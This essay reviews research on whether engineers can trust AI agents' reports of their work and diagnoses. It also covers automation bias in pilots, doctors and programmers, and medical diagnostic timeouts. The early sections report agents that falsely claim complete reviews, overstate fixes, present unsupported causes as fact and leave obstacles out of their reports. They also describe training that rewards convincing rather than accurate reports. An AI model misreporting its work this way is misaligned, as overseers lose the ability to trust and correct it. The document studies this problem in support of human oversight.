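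Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of those incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. The agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of the incomplete runs, did not mention the unread files in 27.5%, and admitted leaving them unread in the rest. The misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. More capable models from the same company did not report incomplete work more honestly.

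The agents falsely claimed a complete review in 409 runs and opened every file in 366. Even if they made the same claim in all 366, more than half of their claims of a complete review would be false.

Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the material. Agents that opened every file missed 32.4% of them, while agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the lines needed to recognize them, and 1.8% when they had not. An overseer can therefore learn a lot from the list of files an agent opened, without repeating the review.

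The 67.9% figure is a poor estimate for everyday work. The researchers made the tasks demanding, partly because agents did not reliably overclaim when given simpler collections of files. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made that model's results worse.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, came closer to everyday work by sampling real conversations between programmers and agents. They compared 435 work reports with the records of what the agents had done. In 162 of the reports (37.24%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported. Of these, 62 contained one such claim, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more. The share of individual claims with these faults is lower, because one was enough for a report to be counted.

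The same team also analyzed 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported when users challenged them. In 69.3%, the agent had overstated its success. In one example, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now be created in time. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run.

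Of the 339 claims, 7.4% concerned an unsupported cause. In one, an application played no sound, and a helper agent suggested that one component might not be receiving audio. The main agent then reported as fact that the component carried no audio, although nobody had isolated it as the cause. This resembles diagnostic momentum, but it happened between two agents.

The low figure for causes may understate how often agents get them wrong, because the collection contains only claims that a user challenged. Users notice a broken program more easily than a wrong explanation for a program that works, as in the payment example.

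An omission can mislead an overseer as much as a false claim. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that its new models more often failed, in two tests, to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI found that the models otherwise performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). When a report mentions no obstacle, an engineer can't tell whether there was none or the agent left it out.

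### How often agents find the right cause

Tests of diagnosis give very different values for p. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) ran 48,000 simulated diagnoses on two sets of failures in cloud software. The models received alerts and a map of the system, and could name up to three candidate causes. A candidate was correct only if it identified both the faulty component and the type of fault. The best model named a correct candidate in 36% of cases on one set and 9% on the other, which had more components and more types of fault. When only the first candidate counted, the best scores were 31% and 3.5%.

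The study used open models that companies could run themselves. These are now well behind the best available, but the study's list of 16 reasoning failures is still useful. Besides anchoring, the list includes blaming the component where a symptom appears instead of the one that caused it, as the payment agent did when it blamed the connection limit.

Recent general-purpose agents do much better. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compared several systems on 90 cloud failures. Codex scored 77.2% for naming the right component first. A model that received the information once and answered immediately scored 65.3%, and agents with hand-designed diagnostic procedures scored between 15.6% and 53.3%. Codex did better on faults in a whole service (81.4%) than on faults in an underlying machine (63.6%). If an engineer used 77% as p in the payment example, a one-hour check would save 4.6 hours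 on average.

An agent's accuracy also depends on the information it has about the system it is diagnosing. OpenRCA is a benchmark in which agents search large volumes of logs and measurements for the cause of a failure. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) describes the strongest earlier agent system on this benchmark, which scored between 34% and 47% on data from a bank, an online market and a telecom company. It scored between 10% and 16% without its knowledge base. A company that has just installed an agent should therefore be careful about relying on a success rate measured elsewhere.

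Agents can also reach the right answer without good evidence. According to *DataTrace* (2026), OpenRCA 2.0 found that a large share of correct answers lacked proper support. *DataTrace* also cites a study of programming agents in which 0.5% to 23.2% of the solutions that passed their tests, depending on the model, came from a chaotic or unverified process. The stopping rule counts a lucky answer as right. But luck on familiar failures may not carry over to new ones, so a good record can overstate p for an unusual incident.

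The answers a benchmark counts as correct can be doubtful too. In *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) took these answers from incident reviews published by five cloud services, including Microsoft Azure and GitHub, and excluded reviews that gave no root cause. If the engineers who wrote a review had stopped investigating too early, the benchmark would count their mistaken cause as correct and penalize an agent for finding the real one.

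### Why training may reward convincing reports

Developers train models partly by having people or other models rate their answers and then making highly rated answers more likely. The raters often can't see everything the model did. Suppose a rater compares two reports on the payment failure. In one, the agent states that the limit was too low and the problem is solved. In the other, it writes that the timeouts stopped after it raised the limit, but that it hasn't ruled out other causes. A rater who can't inspect the system may prefer the first report because it appears to describe finished work. Over many such comparisons, the model learns to write reports like the first one whether or not it has found the cause.

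In 2024 Wen and colleagues showed that training on human ratings can make a model better at convincing evaluators without a matching gain in accuracy. Smyth and colleagues explain overclaiming by citing this result and a finding that assertive answers can seem more factual when they aren't. They add that agents often receive a single score for a whole run. Training can then reinforce a false sentence along with the rest of a highly rated run, although no rater approved that sentence.

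In 2025 OpenAI said its o3 model had made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. It reported reducing the problem by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after this change, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs in OverclaimBench. Yang and colleagues mention a similar effect in Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate the output of an agent's tools. It learned to add assurances of success to that output, which raised its ratings without making its predictions more accurate.

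Raters do not reward every confident answer, though. Yang and colleagues also cite an experiment where persuasive responses with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons. A report probably needs some real work behind it to be convincing, and most of the misleading reports that Yang and colleagues describe came with genuine edits or passing tests.

Smyth and colleagues didn't test whether training causes overclaiming, and they offer a second explanation that doesn't require raters to be fooled. If the training tasks were easy enough, the model always did the work it reported, so nothing in training distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. The difference would appear only later, on longer tasks where the work takes a lot of effort but claiming to have done it still takes little. Letting raters see the transcript would help if they are being fooled, but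 the second explanation also calls for training tasks hard enough for the model to fall short.

### When accepting the report is right

With a 40-hour loss, a one-hour check and d at 0.5, the engineer needs p to be at least 95% before accepting a report unchecked. Accuracy was not close to that in any of the larger tests of diagnosis. *Causely* (2026), a study from the vendor of a diagnostic tool, reports higher figures. Without the tool, Claude Code correctly diagnosed 100% of active faults, and three other agents scored 83% each. With the tool, all four reached 100%. The vendor had an interest in the results with the tool but less reason to overstate the unaided agents' accuracy.

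A perfect score on a short test is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that is right only 61% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting six cases in a row right. To be reasonably sure that p is at least 95%, a company would need about 59 correct reports in a row, each with the true cause established independently. A busy operations team could collect these in a few months if its failures were similar enough to count together.

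When a mistake would do less harm, the engineer can justify stopping at a much lower p. Suppose an agent explains why an internal chart loaded slowly, and a mistake would waste three hours. Even if only half of the agent's reports are right, a one-hour check saves 0.5 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.75 hours on average, which is less than the check takes, so the engineer should accept the report.

Much everyday programming may be like this, because the user tries the result and soon finds out whether it works. In the cases Yang and colleagues traced, dealing with a challenged report took a median of three further messages from the user and under six minutes of recorded agent time. The averages were 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. These figures exclude the time users spent reading and thinking, and false claims that nobody noticed.

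Quicker checks have the opposite effect. If the engineer already knows which request figures to look up, the check takes fifteen minutes instead of an hour and is worth doing until p reaches 98.75%, even with d at only 0.5. For the payment failure, d would be much higher, because those figures would look quite different if the agent were wrong.

Checking every report can take more time than it saves. Suppose a company receives 200 reports a month, 97% of them right, and the other figures are the same as in the payment example. Spending an hour checking each report would take 200 hours and save 120. The company would do better to accept most reports and check those where L is large or the agent is working on an unfamiliar system. It should also start a new record whenever it changes the model behind the agent. The GPT-6.2 models left obstacles out of their reports more often than GPT-6 Astra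 did, even though they were newer and more capable.

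## What people do when a machine hands them a diagnosis

The stopping rule assumes that an engineer who decides to check a report will look at something that could prove it wrong. Psychologists have tested this, usually by giving people a machine that is nearly always right and then making it fail. The people who accepted a wrong diagnosis failed in several ways, which need different remedies. Some had checked too little, some had checked something that could not have exposed the mistake, and some had looked at the evidence against the diagnosis without taking it in.

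### Omission, commission and complacency

Automation bias is relying on a machine instead of finding and weighing evidence oneself. It can lead to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation. An engineer who accepts the payment agent's explanation makes an error of commission. If the agent had reported no problems and the engineer had never learned of the timeouts, that would have been an error of omission. Anthropic's July search missed a fourth incident in a similar way.

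Complacency means monitoring or checking a machine too little. It can go unnoticed for months because it does no harm while the machine is right. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reports that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not cure it.

Complacency can cause both types of error, but it isn't the only cause. A person who makes every necessary check and still follows a wrong diagnosis was not complacent in this sense.

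### A spacecraft simulator with a fault-finding aid

Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin studied these errors with a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. The system runs by itself until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. An alarm then goes off, and an automated aid names the fault. The operator has to order a repair, and the wrong repair leaves the fault in place.

The operator could check the aid's diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs of recent values, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. The researchers worked out beforehand which readings were needed to confirm or reject each diagnosis, usually two to four. The computer logged every click, so the researchers could count how many of these readings a person had checked before accepting a diagnosis.

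Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students on the simulator and divided them into four groups of 14, three with an aid and one without. The researchers told the groups with an aid that it was not perfect and that they should check its diagnoses. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly before it got one wrong.

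Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 (43%) ordered the wrong repair. Without an aid, 13 of 14 students identified the same fault correctly, so it was not especially hard to diagnose. The aid's wrong answer probably caused most of the mistakes.

Of the 18 students who ordered the wrong repair, 11 had opened every reading they needed to check the diagnosis. The researchers had reason to expect otherwise, because in an earlier experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), most of the 21% of participants who followed a wrong diagnosis had not checked it properly.

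Students who caught the aid's mistake spent more time on each reading when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it spent no longer than they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the students who missed it had kept up the routine of checking but had stopped paying attention to what they saw.

Incomplete checking was more common in another of the group's experiments. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey analyzed 23 students, 74% of whom followed an aid's wrong diagnosis. About 80% of those students had skipped at least one relevant reading, and the rest had opened them all. While the aid was still working correctly, students who later caught its mistake had opened an average of 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who missed it.

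The share of people who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from 21% to 74% in experiments with nearly the same simulator. The groups were small, so no single percentage is a good estimate of how often engineers would follow a wrong diagnosis in an agent's report.

The aid was still worth having in the 2012 experiment. Students with the aid correctly diagnosed nearly all of the 18 ordinary faults, while students without it diagnosed about 91%. Over all 19 faults, this comes to about 18.6 correct diagnoses with the aid and 17.3 without it. If people kept checking the aid as these students did, the advantage would disappear once the aid was wrong about one time in five. Codex was wrong slightly more often than that in the cloud-failure tests, but people who often saw an aid fail would probably check it more carefully.

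Manzey and colleagues also varied how much the aid did. One version only named the fault, another also listed the steps for managing it, and a third carried out those steps once the student agreed. The three groups followed the wrong diagnosis about equally often. But students with the third version sent a repair order after about 21 seconds, compared with 28 for the others. They were also more likely to skip confirming a fault when that required intervening in the system.

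The payment agent did even more than the third version, because it had applied its fix before anyone read the report. An engineer could test its explanation by restoring the old connection limit and watching the service under normal traffic. The students tended to skip this type of check.

### Seeing the evidence and missing it

In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues tested whether people had taken in the readings they looked at. They gave 88 students the most automated version of the aid and stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. They then asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown.

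Eleven students accepted the diagnosis. Six of them skipped a necessary check. The other five made every check, but four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, although the screen had shown a much lower value. Only one student knew about all the contradictory readings and still followed the aid, and that student could not give a clear reason. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, four had trouble recalling the readings.

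The questions came after the decision, so the three students may have noticed the low flow and later misremembered it to fit the diagnosis they had accepted. Either way, their answers match Koehler's account of explanation, in which people who assume a hypothesis is true interpret the evidence to fit it. Five students are too few to show how common this is, but the viewing times in the first experiment suggest the same tendency.

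Doctors can also misjudge evidence they did not have to search for. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues. An AI system classified imaginary patients as more or less sensitive to a treatment and recommended more doses for the sensitive ones. In the first experiment, the treatment worked moderately well in both groups. The doctors saw the results but judged the treatment highly effective for patients labeled sensitive and moderately effective for the rest. They made the same mistake in the second experiment, in which patients recovered just as often without the treatment.

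Viñas attributes this partly to a causal illusion, the belief that one event caused another when the two are unconnected. The doctors may have seen more recoveries after treatment in the group that received more doses, which could have misled them even if the labels had not come from an AI. An engineer who takes the end of the timeouts as proof that the agent's explanation was right may be under the same illusion.

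### Wrong advice to pilots and doctors

Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) of pilots whose aircraft had ice on the wings or the tail. One aid told the pilots where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Pilots made more correct decisions with an accurate aid than with no aid, but they did worse than with no aid when the aid was wrong, especially if it had recommended an action. Most often, they went wrong by following the recommendation even though they could feel the aircraft moving in a way that contradicted it.

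A machine's proposal can also affect which alternatives people consider. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) had 30 airline pilots plan route changes with different versions of a planning tool. Some versions left the pilots to work out a route, while another proposed one. The tool's design influenced which alternatives the pilots explored, and pilots who received a poor proposal were more likely to end up with a poor route. The spacecraft students could make a complete set of checks because each fault had a known set of readings. Route planning and the payment failure have no complete set of checks, so the engineer has to think of the retry loop before they can look for it.

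In medicine, a suggested category alone can mislead specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

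In a more recent trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's diagnoses along with ordinary medical resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six ChatGPT answers.

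Other doctors, who did not know which group each physician was in, scored the physicians' reasoning on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. Physicians who received sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those who received advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% of cases with planted errors.

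No group in the trial worked without ChatGPT, so the difference combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. The same applies to the mammogram figures. Only the spacecraft and icing studies show that people did worse with a wrong answer than with no answer. Because all 44 physicians had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course helped them, only that it did not fully protect them.

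About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial. The averages therefore include physicians who never read the planted errors, so the effect on those who did may have been larger. The scores also don't show how the physicians went wrong, because one who copied a diagnosis without considering another could have lost as many points as one who compared several and then misjudged the evidence.

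### Programmers and hidden defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) traced each step of the search in a setting much closer to the oversight of agents. They asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a hidden defect that the checks missed. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code.

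Participants completed 71 tasks with a hidden defect and repaired the defect in 28 of them (39%), although they went beyond the required checks in 65 (91.5%), for example by running the code, rereading the instructions or questioning the agent.

Most of the failures came from checks that could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code for totaling a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a canceled charge would not necessarily reveal this. A participant could expose it by entering a charge and an equal refund, because the total should be zero.

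In 23 tasks, participants made only unhelpful general checks, such as asking the agent to check its own code, and missed the defect. In another five, they tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. They produced evidence of the defect in 35 tasks, but in five of these they failed to recognize it, and in four others they recognized the defect but could not repair it.

The spacecraft students had a fixed set of readings to open, while the programmers had to invent their own tests. This probably explains why so many programmers looked in the wrong place:

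| Experiment | Mistakes that got through | Too few checks | Checks that could not expose the mistake | Evidence seen but missed or dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 18 | 7 | not counted separately | 11 |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 11 | 6 | not counted separately | 5 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 43 | 6 | 28 | 5 |

The last row also includes the four defects that participants recognized but did not repair.

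These results suggest values for d, the chance that a check exposes a wrong report. Participants repaired 26 of the 40 defects (65%) for which they tested a risk specific to the task, and two of the other 31 (6%). If a wrong report loses 40 hours and the agent is right 95% of the time, a check with a d of 0.65 saves 1.3 hours on average. A check with a d of 0.06 saves about seven minutes, so an engineer would do better to accept the report than to spend an hour on general checks.

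The 65% may be too high for engineers who are told to make specific checks, because better programmers may have been more likely to think of such checks themselves. Participants who rated themselves as advanced in Python repaired 57% of the hidden defects, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 17% for beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Success also depended on the type of defect, ranging from 8% on one task to 75% on the refund task.

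On average, participants were only slightly less confident when they missed the defect than when they repaired it. After 79% of the tasks in which they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. An overseer's feeling of having checked enough may therefore be as unreliable as an agent's stated confidence.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful. The sixteen people who repaired one hidden defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a point more thorough, on average, on the task they got right. Comparing ratings between people was much less informative. Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it, but some of the extra time would have gone into repairing the code, so this doesn't prove that slower checking finds more defects.

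The tasks were short, the researchers had planted the defects, and some participants said that little seemed to be at stake. Engineers responsible for a payment service might try harder, but they would also have a much larger system to search.

### How developers review agents at work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025. Almost all of them used agents several times a week. The developers said they rarely watched an agent while it worked and concentrated on reviewing the result.

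Many of them judged the agent's work by something easier to inspect. Some reviewed the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. Others relied on test results instead of reading the code. One developer compared the agent's changes with its stated reasons and closing summary, and was satisfied when they matched. This check can reveal that the agent failed to carry out an action, but it would not catch the payment agent's mistake, because that agent's actions matched its explanation.

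Developers also trusted agents more on unfamiliar subjects, where they were least able to judge the answer. One said of an unfamiliar software library, "I usually will have to trust the model." Another gave the same task to two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Such agreement can mislead, since most shared predictions in tests by Kaddour and colleagues were wrong.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as necessary adaptations to how much work agents produce, and the stopping rule partly supports them. A developer who wants a prototype for a demonstration loses little if the code has a defect. In the interviews, developers relaxed their checks for prototypes, while one who worked on part of a larger system read and approved every line. The habits become risky when developers carry them over to work where mistakes have serious consequences.

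The interviews cannot show how often the habits led to mistakes, because the researchers did not watch the developers work. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as the researchers did. Developers elsewhere may have less time or fewer tools for checking.

### What people learn from seeing the machine fail

Seeing an aid fail once can make people more careful. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, half of the students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Two of these 44 followed another wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail. The students who saw the early failure regained most of their trust after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking, and opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for the others.

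People seem to become wary only of the type of failure they have seen. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, some students saw the aid fail to raise an alarm during training. When it later missed a fault, 18% of them overlooked the fault too, compared with 80% of the students who had only been warned that the aid might fail. But the two groups were about equally likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. An engineer who has seen an agent overlook an outage may watch the service more closely without becoming more skeptical of the agent's explanations.

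Among the programmers, the effect of a failure may have faded quickly. Participants repaired a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases (50%) when the checks had failed in the task just before, but in one of 11 (9%) when they had completed one task with correct code in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people. The tasks also differed in difficulty, but the gap in repair rates remained after the researchers adjusted for this. They call the result suggestive. It conflicts with the lasting change in the spacecraft students' checks, a finding based on more people.

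Feedback on hidden defects appeared to help more. Halfway through the session, the programmers learned how their first three solutions had done. They repaired 28% of the hidden defects before the feedback and 51% after it. They made extra checks about as often as before, but more of the checks were specific to the task, and the programmers recognized the evidence more often when they had it. Every participant received the feedback, so practice could explain part of the improvement.

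Both results suggest that a company could show its engineers some of the agent's past explanations that sounded right but were wrong. An obvious crash would teach them less, because they would learn to look for visible failures. In Dissanayake and colleagues' preliminary interviews, one user of AI tools described the problem of a good record: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

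### Does confident wording do the harm?

If the payment agent's confident tone misled the engineer, its developer could reduce the harm by making the agent express doubt. But if any stated cause would have misled the engineer about as much, cautious wording would help only a little, and the engineer might need to see the evidence before reading the agent's conclusion.

A machine's conclusion can clearly do harm without persuasive language. The spacecraft aid displayed a short message naming a fault, and the radiologists in the mammogram experiment received a suggested category. But a bare answer is not quite neutral, because people may assume it is certain when it comes with no stated doubt.

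Wording also affects how readily people accept an answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, and some of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. When those answers began with words like "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and gave more correct answers themselves, though they still followed some of the wrong ones. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

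Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found in *What large language models know and what people think they know* that people were more confident in an AI model's answers when the explanations were longer, even if the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Changing the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which physicians deferred especially strongly to an AI model's explanation when they saw it first.

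None of these studies isolates the effect of how confidently an agent reports a failure. Participants in the first two studies judged answers to questions and had no logs to search or repairs to approve. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent, assured language increases automation bias, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues complained about agents that give wrong reasons for their actions: "It is very confident, so you don't get to know." The remark can't show whether a hedged explanation would have made the developer check.

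A suitable experiment would give one group of engineers a confident report that wrongly blames a failure on a connection limit, a second group a hedged version of the same report, and a third group the logs with no explanation. It would record which files the engineers opened and whether they found the cause. If those with the hedged version opened more files but still looked only for evidence about the connection limit, the hedge would have made their search longer but no better.

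Hedging also has a drawback when the agent is right. If a developer trained an agent to sound doubtful in every report, engineers might check more often, but they still wouldn't know which reports to check.

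## Diagnostic timeouts: pausing before accepting a conclusion

Companies can also change what engineers do before they accept a report, without changing the agent's wording. An example from medicine is the diagnostic timeout, a planned pause to reconsider a working diagnosis before acting on it. A rule or a prompt usually starts the pause, so it doesn't depend on the doctor feeling unsure. This matters because people who stop looking too early often feel sure, as most of the programmers who missed hidden defects did.

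### How a timeout works

*Implementation of diagnostic pauses in the ambulatory setting* (Huang, Kriegel and Wheaton, 2018) tested a timeout at a primary care clinic. The clinic had reviewed a cluster of its own diagnostic errors and noticed that they involved repeat visits. In one case, doctors mistook a patient's fractured toe for persistent gout. The researchers therefore chose a second urgent visit within two weeks as the trigger for the timeout.

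Two days after that visit, the clinician received an email with a link to a short form and filled it in alone. The form asked for the working diagnosis and any features of the case that went against it. It also asked whether the patient could have a condition a doctor must not miss, such as cancer or a blood clot. The clinician then chose whether to keep the current plan, look something up, order a test, change a medication, arrange another visit or refer the patient to a specialist.

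In the payment example, software could send the engineer a similar form whenever the same service failed twice in two weeks. The engineer would write down the agent's explanation and any facts that didn't fit it, and consider which other cause would do the most damage if they missed it. They could then close the ticket, look up the request figures or call a colleague.

Other timeouts have different triggers and take longer. *Diagnostic Reboot* (Walayat, Chaucer and colleagues, 2021) gave trainee doctors a pocket card to use when a patient's diagnosis was still uncertain 24 hours after admission. Working through the card took 21 minutes on average. In *A pause in pediatrics* (Yale, Cohen and colleagues, 2022), eight clinicians who treated children in hospital chose which cases got a timeout, mostly by intuition.

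These timeouts give the doctor specific steps or questions to work through, rather than just extra time and perhaps an instruction to be careful. An engineer who only spends five more minutes on an agent's report may reread it and find it as convincing as before. Requiring the engineer to name a fact that doesn't fit the agent's conclusion forces them to look beyond the report, because the agent included only facts that fit.

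### Haste or missing knowledge

Whether either kind of pause should help depends on why doctors make mistakes, which researchers disagree about. Both sides start from dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking, such as recognizing a rash at a glance, from slow, deliberate thinking, such as working through a list of possible causes. *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis* (Croskerry, Campbell and Petrie, 2023) describes deliberate thinking as less prone to error. On this view, a pause gives doctors a chance to catch their intuitive mistakes.

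The psychologist Geoffrey Norman and his colleagues think that knowledge matters more than slowing down. In *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine* (2025), Pelaccia, Sherbino, Norman and colleagues argue that fast and slow thinking both draw on what a doctor knows. A doctor who has never learned about a disease will not recognize it at a glance or deduce it in an hour.

The best evidence for Croskerry's side comes from 30 real cases of serious misdiagnosis in emergency departments, which Croskerry and Campbell (2021) studied in *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure*. They questioned the doctors in detail about their reasoning and counted 168 instances of bias, or five to six per case. Anchoring was the most common, with 16 instances, and premature closure had 10. They found a definite lack of knowledge in only five cases. In one of these,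 a doctor treating a patient with Crohn's disease and abdominal pain did not know how often such patients have kidney stones, and so did not consider one.

A pause would not have given that doctor the missing fact. But Croskerry and Campbell conclude that doctors far more often fail to apply knowledge they have, and a pause could help them apply it.

The hindsight objection applies here too, because both reviewers knew that each diagnosis was wrong, and both taught about bias. Croskerry and Campbell reply that people also learn from hindsight, and that an objective reviewer can keep the distortion small. But they had no correctly diagnosed cases to show that they had kept it small. *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* describes a similar dispute over Graber's 100 cases. Graber's team blamed missing knowledge for only about 3% of the errors, but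 critics argue that studies of this type may underestimate its role.

### Telling doctors to slow down

Norman's side relies mainly on experiments. If haste causes many errors, doctors should make fewer of them when told to take their time. *The etiology of diagnostic errors* (Norman, Sherbino and colleagues, 2014) tested this with 204 trainee doctors, who each diagnosed 20 cases on a computer. The researchers told one group, in 2010, to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and another, in 2011, to be careful, thorough and reflective. The quick group took 69 seconds per case and diagnosed 44.5% of the cases correctly. The careful group took 89 seconds and diagnosed 45.0% correctly, a difference in accuracy that could easily be due to chance.

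The two groups came from different years, so one might have been more able than the other. In *Disrupting diagnostic reasoning*, Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem by randomly assigning 152 trainees and 46 emergency physicians to fast or slow instructions. The slow group took 73 seconds per case and the fast group 55, again with no effect on accuracy. Experience did make a large difference, with the emergency physicians right 71% of the time and the trainees 43%. The physicians were also faster.

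In a further experiment by members of the same group, 47 trainees diagnosed 16 cases quickly and were then allowed to reconsider every answer. They spent an average of 97 seconds on each case the first time and 17 seconds the second time. They changed 60 of 745 answers, and the number of fully correct answers rose from 309 to 322. The answers they changed had been less accurate than the rest, which suggests the trainees had some sense of which answers were weak, but they left most of their mistakes unchanged.

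Quick answers are not especially likely to be wrong, either. Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021) compared each trainee's correct diagnoses with the same trainee's mistakes in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*. Correct diagnoses took 115 seconds on average and incorrect ones 129. Difficult cases take more time and produce more errors, so this difference doesn't mean that thinking longer causes mistakes. But it does mean that a company could not find doubtful decisions just by looking for fast ones.

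Staal and colleagues had hoped to compare mistakes caused by bias with other mistakes, but their attempt to induce a bias failed. In the few cases where trainees gave the answer the researchers had tried to bias them toward, they took 115 seconds, as long as for correct answers, while other mistakes took 136 seconds. The difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, biased mistakes may feel as easy as correct answers, which would fit Croskerry's view.

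Croskerry and Campbell object that written cases leave out most of what makes diagnosis hard, such as interruptions, fatigue and patients who are difficult to read. They cite a review in which 77% of 213 studies of bias in medicine used hypothetical cases. Monteiro and colleagues did add interruptions, which made no difference to accuracy. The more important limitation here is that written cases gave participants in the second-look experiment no way to resume a search they had ended too early. They could reconsider the same facts, but they could not look anything up or order another test.

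Unlike the participants in the experiments, the engineer with the payment report can get the decisive request figures in fifteen minutes. The experiments are good evidence against telling an engineer to reread the report slowly, but they provide much less evidence about a pause that leads the engineer to open those figures.

Teachers of emergency medicine still disagree about debiasing. *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing* (Ginsburg, 2025) presents a lecture for new trainees that assumes most medical errors come from faulty thinking rather than lack of knowledge. Pelaccia and colleagues (2025) wrote that research does not support teaching trainees to correct their biases through deliberate analysis. Both could be right about different errors, and a timeout could still be useful if it also gave people information they lacked.

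### Changed plans without proof of fewer errors

In Yale and colleagues' year-long pilot of diagnostic timeouts, clinicians took new actions in every case, and in more than half of the cases the timeout did not confirm the first diagnosis. Only one timeout took long enough to be a burden. However, the pilot had no comparison group, and the clinicians chose cases they already doubted, so they might have changed their plans without a timeout.

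In Walayat and colleagues' study, the trainees made a new plan for all seven patients for whom they used the card. In the three months before the card was available, they had done so for 20 of 25 similar patients. They also named a new leading diagnosis for six of the seven patients, compared with 13 of the 25, but this difference largely disappeared after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Some of the new diagnoses were only more precise versions of the old ones, such as "aspiration pneumonia" in place of "pneumonia".

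When software chose the cases, doctors changed much less. Huang and colleagues sent 135 prompts, and clinicians answered 82 of them (61%), on average more than six days after the visit. In 48 of the answers (59%), the clinician named evidence against the working diagnosis, such as a treatment that hadn't worked. Only 13% said they would do anything differently, so most clinicians who recognized contrary evidence kept their plan. They may have been right to, since a single odd finding rarely overturns a diagnosis.

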